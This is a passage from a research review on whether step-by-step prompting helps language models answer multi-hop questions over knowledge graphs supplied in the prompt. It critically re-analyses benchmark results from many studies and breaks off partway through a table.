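These experiments most naturally suggest that written steps can be a way of searching memory. When a model lists the kings of Nepal, it is producing text that makes the tenth name easier to retrieve, not deducing that name from the first nine. In the sum over chains, the model fills the chain with facts from its weights, and these raise the probability of the right answer. Retrieval doesn't explain the whole benefit, because the filler experiment shows that a chain with no content also helps. But the recovery of stored facts, the larger gains on obscure ones and the effect of the extracted lists all point to retrieval.

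This also helps explain the near-zero average in the 2024 survey. When the evidence is in the prompt, a model needs to recall less from memory, and a short chain of look-ups involves little of the calculation that steps help with. A four-cell comparison would then show that steps help less with the graph than without it.

Recalling facts from memory could also do harm when the supplied evidence differs from what the model learned in training. In the example where an edited graph lists the French franc as France's currency, a model that first recalls facts about France is likely to recall the euro. The closed-book experiments cannot show whether this happens, because they gave the model no evidence.

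## Step-by-step and direct answers when the graph is in the prompt

Canedo ran the most direct test of whether written steps still help when the prompt supplies the facts. He wrote a graph of 50 triples into the prompt for each of 125 questions about Wikidata and had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answer with and without an instruction to reason in steps.

The 82 questions with one or two hops come from LC-QuAD 2.0, and the 43 with three or more come from QALD-10; both datasets are public. The ordinary prompt instructs the model to use only the provided facts and to reply with a line beginning "Answer:", followed by a list of the triples it used. A program reads the answer line and computes token F1 against the correct answers. If a question has several answers, the program pairs the model's names with the correct ones, in any order. The step-by-step version adds "think step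 by step, follow connections one hop at a time" to the prompt.

Scores fell at every depth for which Canedo gives a figure. The baseline scores in this table are approximate and come from separate runs of the ordinary prompt.

| Hops | Questions | F1, ordinary prompt | Change with the step instruction | Equivalent loss in whole questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 0.56 | −0.020 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.32 | −0.043 | 1.2 |
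| 4 | 12 | 0.22 | −0.031 | 0.4 |

The last column is the change multiplied by the number of questions. At four hops, a drop of 0.37 in one question's average score would account for the entire loss.

Canedo concludes that the instruction compounded errors, but he gives no confidence intervals for these differences. Another experiment in the paper, in which he replaced the distractors with triples about unrelated entities and kept the answer path, gives some idea of the noise. F1 changed by +0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031 over all 125 questions. If the step-by-step differences vary as much from question to question, their intervals would be about ±0.05 at two and three hops and ±0.08 at four, so all three would include zero. Pooling all three groups (77 questions) gives an average loss of 0.030, with an interval of about ±0.032. The distractor experiment also changed F1 by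 −0.021 at two hops. Canedo reads this as no effect, but he counts a slightly smaller change of −0.020 against step-by-step prompting.

The numbers therefore make a large benefit from the instruction unlikely, but they are compatible with no effect at all.

### Whether the steps came before the answer

Steps can only change an answer if the model writes them first. The ordinary prompt requires the answer at the top of the reply, and Canedo doesn't mention lifting that requirement for the step-by-step version. A model that obeyed both instructions would have answered and then explained, so the only difference between the two conditions before the answer would have been a sentence in the prompt. Some models may have written steps above the answer line anyway. Canedo reports that his program never had to fall back on reading free text with this kind of prompt, so failed extraction probably didn't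 cause the drop, but this doesn't show whether any steps came before the answer line.

The direct condition has the opposite problem, because up to four of the six models may have reasoned in both conditions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini are reasoning models, and the two Gemini 2.5 models also have a thinking stage. In 971 trials across the study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini returned no visible text because their reasoning had used up the limit of 2,048 tokens. Canedo reran those trials with a limit of 16,384.

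Many of the deeper questions also don't suit an instruction to go one hop at a time. Canedo counts hops as the number of relations in the database query. Of the 43 questions with three or more hops, only 11 form a chain in which each fact leads to the next. In another ten, at least three relations describe the same entity, as in a question about someone with a particular employer, birthplace and award. A further 17 follow one relation repeatedly, for example up a hierarchy of categories.

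In other cases, no reasoning over the graph could have produced the answer. All the correct answers appear in 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD graphs but in only 16 of the 43 QALD graphs. For the question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the program that built the graph picked the wrong Alexander and supplied triples about Alexander von Humboldt and Jenson Button. Every question with three or more hops comes from QALD, so the drop may be larger at three hops than at two because of the dataset rather than the number of hops.

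### Writing the evidence first and taking one hop at a time

Canedo's second experiment avoids the problem of order by having the models list their evidence before the answer, which makes the evidence a short chain of written steps. The share of cited triples that occur in the graph rose by 0.028, while answer F1 fell by 0.021. The rise shows that the models invented or misquoted fewer facts. Canedo infers that they also found relevant triples more often, without reasoning better from them, but the share doesn't measure relevance because it counts distractors and triples on the answer path equally. He again gives no interval for the drop in F1, which is about the size of the changes he treats as noise elsewhere.

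In his third experiment, a program rather than the model split each multi-hop query into its links. At each step, the model received only the correct triples for that link and the answer from the previous step.

| Facts the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Answer path, one link at a time | 0.520 |
| Answer path, all at once | 0.604 |
| Full graph of 50 triples | 0.578 |

The first two rows are the best comparison because both leave out the distractors. The model scored 0.084 lower when it received the path in pieces. Canedo attributes this to the model losing its view of the whole path. An incomplete answer at one step would have this effect, because the next step no longer includes the triples needed to correct it. Splitting the query also makes little sense for questions in which several relations describe one entity.

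This result counts against the idea that multi-hop questions are hard mainly because the model takes on too much at once, since feeding it the right facts one link at a time should then have helped. The result doesn't carry over to ordinary step-by-step prompting, where the model writes its own steps and can look back at any triple in the graph.

### Finding a fact and combining two

Earlier work on graphs in prompts focused more on how the facts were arranged than on how the model reasoned. In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) compared shuffled triples with the same facts rewritten as sentences. On 2,000 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, ChatGPT scored 16% with no facts, 21% when a text-generation model had turned the answer path into prose, and 51% when the same path was given as triples. The rewriting might have introduced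 errors, so they repeated the comparison with documents written by people and triples that annotators had extracted from those documents.

| 800 questions per depth | ChatGPT, document | ChatGPT, triples | GPT-4o, document | GPT-4o, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 25.3% | 73.4% | 29.2% | 73.4% |
| 2 hops | 14.3% | 19.9% | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| 3 hops | 14.0% | 18.3% | 12.7% | 19.4% |

The triples gave a large advantage on questions about one stated fact, and a small one on questions that required combining two. Written reasoning steps seem like they should close this gap, but Dai and colleagues did not ask for reasoning in the "prompt strategies" they tested next. They grouped the triples by relevance, ranked them, or printed a relevance score beside each one. ChatGPT did best with the scores, and two smaller Vicuna models did best with the ranking.

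Results from a later dataset cast doubt on whether combining facts was the real obstacle. In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) used a language model to generate questions of up to five hops and verified each answer path with a database query. As a final check, they gave GPT-4o-mini each candidate test question with only the triples needed to answer it. They kept a question if the model answered correctly on both tries with at least one of two wordings. Only 8 of 1,630 questions failed. Without any facts, the same model answered 21% of the final test set correctly.

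GPT-4o-mini is weaker than the GPT-4o that scored 19% on three-hop questions for Dai and colleagues, so the difference must lie largely in the questions and the surrounding facts. Dai and colleagues wrote their questions by filling templates and having ChatGPT paraphrase the result, which may have left some unclear, and their models had to find the path in a whole document's worth of triples. If a model can combine the right facts once it has them, it needs written steps only to find those facts among the others. The benefit of steps should then depend on how much irrelevant material the prompt contains.

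### Smaller models on medical questions

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs*, compared no special prompt with three reasoning prompts. They asked the model to reason in steps (chain of thought), to explore and compare several lines of reasoning (tree of thought), or to organise the retrieved facts into a structured map as it reasoned (MindMap). They tried each one with separate facts, connected paths and larger subgraphs.

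Their clearest results come from ExplainCPE, a set of 507 multiple-choice questions from China's licensing exam for pharmacists. The model, Qwen1.5-7B, answered 60.1% of them correctly without a graph.

| Retrieved evidence | No special prompt | Chain of thought | Tree of thought | MindMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.9% | 59.5% |
| Paths | 63.2% | 58.7% | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| Subgraphs | 66.7% | 63.2% | 61.2% | 56.2% |

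Accuracy fell with every reasoning prompt, by 3.4 to 4.5 points with chain of thought and by 8 to 14 points with MindMap, the most elaborate prompt. When the evidence was given as paths, chain of thought lowered the model's score below what it got with no graph. With about 500 questions, a loss of 4 points could be partly chance, but the loss with MindMap is too large for that.

These losses may not hold for other graphs or larger models. For the exam datasets, the researchers had a language model extract triples from the questions, and the sample prompt in their appendix includes the correct answer. A retrieved fact may therefore come close to stating the answer. A model can then answer correctly by copying that fact, and further reasoning can do little except lead it to a wrong answer. Qwen1.5-7B is also a small model from early 2024, and the researchers compressed it to fit their hardware.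 Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that step-by-step prompting mainly helps large models.

The other two datasets in the comparison contain medical consultations with free-text answers, which a language model rated for correctness. The figures below are for prompts that give the evidence as separate facts.

| Rated correctness | No special prompt | Chain of thought | Tree of thought | MindMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
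| GenMedGPT-5K (English, single exchange) | 99.2 | 97.4 | 69.9 | 96.6 |
| CMCQA (Chinese, several exchanges) | 100.0 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 93.8 |

Ratings this close to 100 can show harm from a reasoning prompt but have almost no room to show a benefit. ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in wording with a reference answer, reverses the order on the English set, rising from 10.3 with no special prompt to 14.7 with chain of thought and 17.8 with MindMap. Shorter answers would produce that pattern, since ROUGE-L penalises extra words. Yuan and colleagues conclude that special prompts after retrieval are not very important. That is reasonable for models of this size with graphs this close to the answer key, but these results provide little evidence about larger models or independently built graphs.

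### Long contexts and refusals to answer

Step-by-step prompting looks much better in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026). The paper uses KET-RAG, a system that extracts a knowledge graph from a collection of documents and retrieves parts of it for each question. The retrieved material averages about 10,000 tokens, roughly 15 times the length of Canedo's graphs written as prose, and mixes triples with descriptions, summaries and raw text.

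The researchers took 500 questions each from the multi-hop datasets HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answered every question from the same retrieved material under each prompt. In one step-by-step prompt, the researchers asked the model for ordinary sub-questions. In another, they asked it to write the question as a short query in SPARQL, the standard language for querying graphs of triples, then fill in each unknown from the context, and finally answer. No program ran the query. For the Orvane question, the model would write one pattern for the company's founder and another for the founder's birthplace, then look for a fact that matches each.

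Both kinds of steps beat direct answering for both models on all three datasets. The table gives the SPARQL prompt results for which refusal rates are available in both conditions. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of attempted questions that the model got right.

| Dataset and model | Correct, direct → steps | Declined to answer | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
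| HotpotQA, 8B | 67.0% → 70.6% | 12.2% → 5.8% | 76% → 75% |
| HotpotQA, 70B | 78.0% → 80.2% | 7.8% → 8.2% | 85% → 87% |
| MuSiQue, 8B | 23.6% → 28.8% | 52.0% → 20.6% | 49% → 36% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 8B | 31.4% → 45.6% | 46.0% → 21.6% | 58% → 58% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 70B | 48.8% → 61.0% | 34.8% → 30.6% | 75% → 88% |

The smaller model gained by attempting more questions, and it was no more accurate on the ones it attempted. On MuSiQue, its correct answers rose by about 5 points while its wrong answers rose from 24% to 51%. Zarrinkia and colleagues suggest that writing the query forces the model to engage with the question instead of declining, which helps only if a wrong answer is no worse than a refusal. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the larger model gained by getting far more of its attempts right, while declining almost as often as before.

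The smaller model did better with ordinary sub-questions than with the SPARQL form on HotpotQA (75.6%) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (52.6%). The larger model did better with the SPARQL form, most clearly on MuSiQue, where it scored 43.8%, compared with 38.2% with sub-questions and 35.2% with a direct answer. The smaller model more often wrote queries with faulty syntax, which may explain why it did worse with SPARQL.

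The gains persist among questions whose correct answer appears somewhere in the retrieved material, so they don't come only from the model guessing when retrieval has failed. Neither model has a separate thinking stage, so no reasoning came before their direct answers. However, the accuracy measure is lenient, because it can accept a reply that merely contains the correct string. By exact match, the smaller model's gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA shrinks from 14.2 to 6.8 points, and its gain on HotpotQA disappears. The larger model's gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA falls only from 12.2 to 11.8 points.

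Context length could explain why these results differ from Canedo's. Zarrinkia and colleagues tested this indirectly with a program that keeps the material connected to the question's entities and cuts the context to about 4,000 tokens. The table shows how many points the SPARQL steps added before and after the cut.

| Gain from steps | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, about 10,000 tokens | +2.2 | +8.6 | +12.2 |
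| 70B, about 4,000 tokens | +0.4 | +2.4 | +6.2 |
| 8B, about 10,000 tokens | +3.6 | +5.2 | +14.2 |
| 8B, about 4,000 tokens | +13.0 | +11.2 | +25.4 |

The larger model's results fit the explanation. After a program removed much of the irrelevant material, the model's direct answers improved and steps added less. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that seven open models answering without reasoning were more accurate with a compact set of sufficient facts than with facts ranked by relevance. But the smaller Llama model's direct answers got slightly worse with the shortened context, and steps helped it much more. That context is arranged by distance from the question's entities, and perhaps a small model can use the arrangement only when the prompt gives it a procedure.

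### Experiments with all four cells

None of the experiments so far has a step-by-step condition without the graph, so they can't show whether the graph changes how much the steps help. Few studies test both step-by-step and direct answers, each with and without the graph, on the same questions. Those that come closest change something else along with the steps.

*Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called OKGQA. Its questions, such as why Nixon chose to resign in 1974, need paragraph-length answers. The supplied facts come from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph derived from Wikipedia. Two measures of factual precision split each answer into single statements and report the share supported by Wikipedia (FActScore) or a web search (SAFE). A language model also rates the quality of each answer. One of these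 ratings is called correctness, but the paper defines it as clarity and specificity.

The table gives GPT-4o's scores without and with steps. The step-by-step condition combines chain of thought with self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes a vote over their answers.

| GPT-4o, direct → steps | No graph | Triples | Paths | Subgraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "correctness" | 60.4 → 66.6 | 65.4 → 67.3 | 69.4 → 71.5 | 71.6 → 73.6 |
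| FActScore | 55.3 → 53.2 | 72.5 → 71.5 | 75.6 → 74.5 | 75.3 → 75.4 |
| SAFE | 82.5 → 79.0 | 89.2 → 88.1 | 90.2 → 89.1 | 90.8 → 89.1 |

Answering step by step raised the rating by 6 points without the graph and by about 2 points with it, regardless of the form the facts took. The interaction is therefore about −4 points, the direction expected from the closed-book results. Steps also made the answers slightly less factual, and this drop was smaller with the graph. The graph had a much larger effect on factuality, raising FActScore by 17 to 20 points for direct answers. With the graph, most of the changes in FActScore from adding steps are about 1 point, close to the uncertainty Sui and colleagues report for single scores.

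Neither kind of measure quite suits a four-cell comparison. A rating for clarity may reward the orderly prose that step-by-step prompting tends to produce. Factual precision is the share of an answer's statements that are true, so an answer with ten true statements and two false ones scores below an answer with only three statements, all true. No condition combines the graph with chain of thought without also sampling many answers, so the effect of writing steps can't be separated from the effect of sampling.

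Sui and colleagues also damaged the graphs by deleting links, redirecting them, or swapping and replacing relations. Direct answers based on triples or paths lost their FActScore advantage over step-by-step answers without a graph once about half of the links were damaged. Answers based on subgraphs were less affected by the damage. When they replaced relations with similar but wrong ones, using the graph still gave better results as long as fewer than 40% of the links had changed. Because the step-by-step answers used no graph, this comparison shows how bad a graph has to be before the model's memory is the better source, but not whether steps make a model more or less likely to repeat a false triple.

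*StepChain GraphRAG* (2025) reports the opposite interaction. Its scores are averages for GPT-4o over the same three multi-hop datasets that Zarrinkia and colleagues used.

| Exact match | No graph | Graph | Gain from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 20.8% | 22.1% | +1.3 points |
| Question split into parts | 36.3% | 48.0% | +11.7 points |
| Gain from splitting | +15.6 points | +25.9 points | Interaction: +10.4 |

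Splitting the question helped more with the graph than without it. But in this system the parts also guide the graph search, so splitting the question changes the evidence the model receives. Searching with a whole multi-hop question often misses the second fact, because the question doesn't name the entity that fact is about. A separate search for each part can find it. The larger gain with the graph probably reflects better retrieval at least as much as better reasoning, and the retrieval benefit would not appear in a study that fixes the supplied graph in advance.

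*TAG-EQA* (2025) covers even more conditions, combining direct, worked-example and step-by-step prompts with text, a graph of causes and effects, or both. Without the graph, steps had mixed effects. The GPT results can't isolate those effects because GPT-3.5 answered the prompts without steps and GPT-4o answered the step-by-step ones. The questions are about how events influence each other, which takes more inference than looking up a recorded fact, so reasoning may help more on such tasks. In *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025), a large study of models that make predictions about the items in a network, switching on reasoning consistently raised accuracy for Phi-4 and Qwen models.

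A cleaner experiment would be easy to build from these parts. The questions that Cattaneo and colleagues generated have verified paths of different lengths within one dataset, so using them would separate the effect of depth from that of the source. An experimenter could add a controlled number of distractors, use models whose thinking stage can be switched off, and require the answer at the end of the reply. Even then, a correct answer might come from memory, because the questions would be about real entities. The existing results have the same serious problem. On the QALD questions, Canedo's models scored 0.427 without the graph when they were allowed to answer from memory, and 0.270 with it when the prompt told them to use only the supplied facts.

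## Tests on invented facts that the model cannot have memorised

Current models can answer many popular benchmark questions without reading the evidence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* by asking each question without documents and then with the documents that contain the answer. The questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which Zarrinkia and colleagues also used, and from QASC, a multiple-choice science test.

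They also tested a version of each dataset produced by their program, SeedRG, which uses a language model to replace the names in a question and its documents with unfamiliar ones of the same kind. For example, the Hurlingham Reggae Band becomes Mellow Vibes Harmony. SeedRG then discards any question that a model answers correctly without the documents in one of three attempts. Each cell below gives the original score, then the score after renaming.

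| Dataset and model | Correct without documents | Correct with the right documents |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5 | 50% → 1% | 84% → 43% |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% → 14% | 93% → 73% |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% → 4% | 81% → 51% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5 | 63% → 11% | 83% → 57% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% → 13% | 93% → 79% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% → 6% | 81% → 57% |
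| QASC, GPT-5 | 75% → 14% | 93% → 85% |
| QASC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% → 17% | 99% → 86% |
| QASC, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% → 16% | 98% → 92% |

Each dataset has only 70 to 100 questions, so most of these figures could be off by about 10 points, but the leak is far larger. Renaming removes most of it, and lucky guesses may explain much of what remains on QASC.

Accuracy with the right documents also fell, by as much as 41 points. Either memory had been helping the models even when they had the documents, or the automatic rewriting had damaged some of the questions.

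### What renaming removes

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, renamed entities more carefully. They used linked facts from Wikidata to write two sets of documents that were identical except that one used real names and the other invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Without documents, models scored an F1 of about 20 on multi-hop questions with real names and almost 0 with invented ones. Given ten documents, including all the relevant ones, they scored at least as high with invented names as with real ones.

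They attribute this to the model having no memories that could distract it from the text. Invented names therefore don't by themselves make a question harder, and the drop in the SeedRG results is probably partly due to flaws in the rewriting.

Renaming removes facts about particular people and places but keeps general knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors or that a parent's parent is a grandparent. A random graph with meaningless labels removes most of that too. This makes the test cleaner but less realistic, because models normally use what they know to make sense of what they read. Gu and colleagues point out that a failure on invented facts alone is ambiguous, because the reasoning may be too hard or the model may lack background knowledge it usually relies on.

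Their second task shows how often written reasoning draws on such background. Models had to get from one page to another by following links. When they saw only the links, 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 60% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's mentioned something that had not appeared on any page the model had visited. When they could also read the pages, the rates fell to 35% and 15%. With invented names, the rate was zero. A test on invented facts can thus show how well steps organise the supplied evidence, but it does not measure any help or harm from recalled facts.

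### Following a chain

The Wikidata half of *ImplicitHop* tests how far a model can follow a chain without written steps. The prompt contains the facts of one chain under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that use the same relations. Here is a three-hop example with one decoy, extending the Orvane example.

```
(Carrow Institute, city, Aldmere)
(Orvane Instruments, founder, Mirel Tasko)
(Quillon Optics, founder, Dessa Roule)
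(Halverin Polytechnic, city, Port Ellery)
(Mirel Tasko, employer, Halverin Polytechnic)
(Dessa Roule, employer, Carrow Institute)

In which city is the employer of the founder of Orvane Instruments?
```

The model has to go from Orvane Instruments to Mirel Tasko, then to Halverin Polytechnic, then to Port Ellery. Every relation in the benchmark has a single value, so each look-up has only one result. The decoy is a second city, so the model can't find the answer just by looking for a city.

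With reasoning off, three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly. Kimi's accuracy then fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. By six hops the other two were at chance, which is about 6% for choosing the end of one of the 17 chains at random.

Kimi's accuracy falls more steeply as the chains get longer. It is multiplied by 0.82 from three hops to four, by 0.72 from four to five, and by 0.50 from five to six. These factors would be equal if every hop had the same independent risk of error. The pattern looks more like a limit on how many look-ups the model can complete before it answers than like a constant error rate.

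The models did much worse when the facts were only in memory, even though they had answered every one-hop question correctly. They got 37–64% of two-hop questions right, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, six-hop accuracy was 36–71%, compared with 4–29% under invented names and 2–6% from memory. Having the facts in both memory and the prompt therefore gave higher accuracy than the sum of the two separate scores. A model that fails to follow a link in the prompt may be able to recall it from memory. Real names also make some answers more plausible than others, which could help even without exact recall. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

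The near-perfect scores on short chains may be limited to large, recent models. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models tended to guess at random on two-hop questions when the prompt contained distracting statements. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, lists the simplest two-hop retrieval among the weaknesses that standard benchmarks hide. Its Transformer models recalled a single stated fact at least 99.5% of the time, even with 500 unrelated tokens in between.

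### Searching a branching graph

The other half of *ImplicitHop* uses random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes, with about three links per node. The labels are random pairs of letters, and each question is about the nodes exactly a given number of hops from a starting node.

```
Edges: KA-RM, KA-TB, RM-TB, RM-WD, TB-WD, TB-PL, WD-HC

Name one node exactly two hops from KA.
```

KA's neighbours are RM and TB. RM links to KA, TB and WD, and TB links to KA, RM, WD and PL. KA is the start, and RM and TB are only one hop away, which leaves WD and PL as the correct answers. A model that just follows two links could go from KA to RM to TB and give a wrong answer. To be sure of a correct answer, it has to find all of KA's neighbours and rule them out.

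When asked for a direct neighbour, the same three models were right in 99–100% of cases. When asked for a node two hops away, they were right in only 9% to 40%. In graphs of this size and density, roughly one node in seven is two hops from the start, so naming a node at random would be right about 14% of the time. Listing every node at two hops was harder still, and no model got more than 12% of the lists right. Twelve other models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

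Branching is the most likely reason that these models fail at two hops here, although they could follow three links in a chain. The graphs also have more links than a two-hop prompt with its decoys, and their links have no meaning or direction, but a later test in this section that changes only the branching supports this explanation.

### Direct answers and written steps on invented facts

These results suggest that written steps should help on six-hop chains and branching graphs, where there is much room for improvement, but not on two-hop chains, where accuracy is already 100%. Steps let the model do one look-up at a time, which suits these harder problems. But *ImplicitHop* kept reasoning off throughout and has no step-by-step condition, so the prediction needs other evidence.

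*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) tested this most directly. Its program generates a fictional community of people with relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies, a short article about each person, and questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" The articles list only immediate family, so finding a nephew takes two steps, first finding the sibling and then the sibling's son. The table shows F1 with every article in the prompt.

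| Direct → step-by-step | 50 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.2 → 50.7 | 16.8 → 41.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.6 → 48.4 | 11.6 → 26.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.5 → 34.6 | 17.4 → 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 42.4 → 52.4 | 18.3 → 19.7 |

With 50 people, scores on the easiest questions were nearly perfect with either prompt. As the number of required steps grew, direct answers got worse quickly, while step-by-step answers declined less. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, declined more slowly than the others even with the direct prompt, presumably because it reasoned with either prompt. We would expect this pattern from the argument about links.

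But the prompts also differed in their examples. The step-by-step prompt included worked examples with handwritten reasoning, some of which explained family terms, such as that an uncle is a parent's brother. The direct prompt had no examples. Older results cited in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggest that this difference matters. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had to determine whether two nodes in a random graph were connected. Without examples, asking for steps raised its accuracy from 63% to 69%. With examples in both prompts, it scored 77% with or without steps. But those graphs needed very little search, so the results don't show how much steps help on longer paths.

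In *PhantomWiki*, adding irrelevant material to the prompt did not increase the gain from reasoning steps. Going from 50 to 500 people made the prompt about ten times longer, but the gain stayed close to 24 points for GPT-4o and fell from 23 to 14 points for Llama. This counts against the idea that steps help mainly by picking out the right facts from a crowded prompt.

Reasoning steps also can't replace missing evidence when the model has nothing to recall. In another condition, Gong and colleagues gave the models only the four most relevant articles from a single search. A search for David's article doesn't find his friend's, so facts later in the chain were often missing. With 50 people, step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4o's score from 20.5 to 14.1 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 13.4, though Llama's rose slightly.

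In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples instead of supplying the facts in the prompt. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. They learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. But when asked to answer directly, for example to say where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance. The training had included direct answers to questions of this form about 450 other couples, so the models had already seen examples of the task.

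They suggest that a model learns "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ and as an input when it learns about Hay's birthplace, and that it can't easily turn the output into an input internally. Writing the name down does this, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input.

The researchers also warn against drawing broad conclusions from this failure. Llama 3 8B's direct answers were better than chance when both facts were in the prompt. It also got about 20% right when the first fact was invented and the second was a real one from its original training. Facts added by brief extra training may be unusually hard to combine, so the gap between direct and step-by-step answers may be smaller for facts that models learn in the ordinary way.

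### Reasoning models on random graphs

Rameshkumar and colleagues asked models to find a path between two nodes in a graph listed in the prompt. On an existing set of random graphs, GPT-4o found a valid path 75% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so 99% of the time. DeepSeek V3 scored 79%, and R1, a reasoning model built from V3, scored 96%. Comparing V3 with R1 is close to comparing the same model with reasoning off and on, although R1 also had further training.

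They then built harder graphs and measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of search rounds needed to identify the correct first link. The reasoning models solved graphs with larger lookaheads than the ordinary models could, but the accuracy of all the models eventually fell to zero. This happened at smaller lookaheads when the starting node had more branches.

The researchers also tested graphs that were a single chain. All the models did much better on these than on graphs with just two branches at the start, which supports the idea that branching explains the two results in *ImplicitHop*. The models still failed on very long chains, unless the prompt listed the links in the order of the path.

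The researchers read R1's written reasoning in 20 cases where it wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15, it had overlooked a link in the prompt and then continued sensibly from the mistake. Such failures should be rare in ordinary questions about a knowledge graph, because accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, while about 99% of node pairs in a large graph taken from Wikidata have a lookahead below 100.

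Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026), in *GraphWalk*, used random graphs that look more like a company database. The nodes and links have types and properties, all with nonsense names. Ordinary models answered either with the whole graph in the prompt or with tools that look up a node, list its neighbours or list the values of a property. Two reasoning models got the whole graph in the prompt and no tools. The table shows correct answers on graphs of up to 100 nodes, with ten questions of each type.

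| What the question asks for | GPT-4.1, graph | GPT-4.1, tools | o4-mini, graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes with a given property | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Nodes joined by a link that lacks a given property value | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All links with a given property | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| The node with the most links of one type | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Nodes within a few hops of a given node | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| A property of a node at least two hops away | 3 | 4 | 4 |
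| Pairs of nodes joined through a third type | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Five other types together (50 questions) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total out of 120 | 21 | 35 | 59 |

Twelve of GPT-4.1's 14 extra correct answers with the tools came from the first two rows, which involve at most one link, although Ghandi and colleagues present the tools as a way to get multi-hop reasoning from ordinary models. Its average F1 fell from 0.48 to 0.43 with the tools despite the extra correct answers, so it earned less partial credit. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because only the prompt with tools told the model to think step by step.

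The reasoning model's lead over GPT-4.1 with the same graph is more informative, because it is large both on questions about paths and on questions that require checking every link of one type, where the answer is never more than one hop away. The value of steps therefore seems to depend on how many separate look-ups a question needs, not just the number of hops. This also fits the results on branching graphs, where two hops can require checking a dozen links.

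When the graph grew from 150 to 500 nodes, with the other settings fixed, the accuracy of o4-mini, which reasoned over the whole graph, fell from 37.5% to 4.2%. GPT-4.1 with tools fell only from 28.3% to 26.7%, because it could look up a few nodes at a time whatever the graph's size.

### More links with real facts

Few tests on invented facts switch reasoning on and off within one model, but a few tests on real facts do. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. The two modes did about equally well on the separate sub-questions, but thinking was clearly better on the full question that combined them.

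In *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026), Qwen3 models answered questions using retrieved text. Thinking often helped most on multi-hop questions, and it slightly hurt performance on single-hop questions with one method that searches during reasoning. With ordinary retrieval, however, it helped most on single-hop questions. Canedo's slight losses at every depth also don't fit the pattern of larger gains on multi-hop questions, though his models may have answered before writing any steps.

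*Omanic* (2026) sorted multi-hop questions by how many of the underlying facts a model got wrong when asked about each separately. Even when the model got every fact right, its direct answers to the full question were correct only about 60% of the time, which left room for reasoning steps to help. The gain from steps shrank with each fact the model got wrong, and disappeared at three.

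## Tests in which the supplied evidence is wrong, incomplete or contradicts memory

Tests with invented facts measure how well a model can use a graph when it has no relevant facts to recall. In tests with real facts, experimenters keep the question the same, alter the evidence and check whether the answer changes to match.

### One question with five graphs

Pham and colleagues built GRACE on this design, using questions from LC-QuAD 2.0. For each question, a program ran the database query on Wikidata and extracted the answer path with its neighbouring facts. It then altered this intact graph in four ways, giving five graphs per question. Pham and colleagues kept the 4,028 of 6,046 candidate questions for which all five graphs passed their checks, which left 20,140 pairs of question and graph.

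| Graph | What it contains for the Paris question | Correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The path from Paris to France to the euro | Euro |
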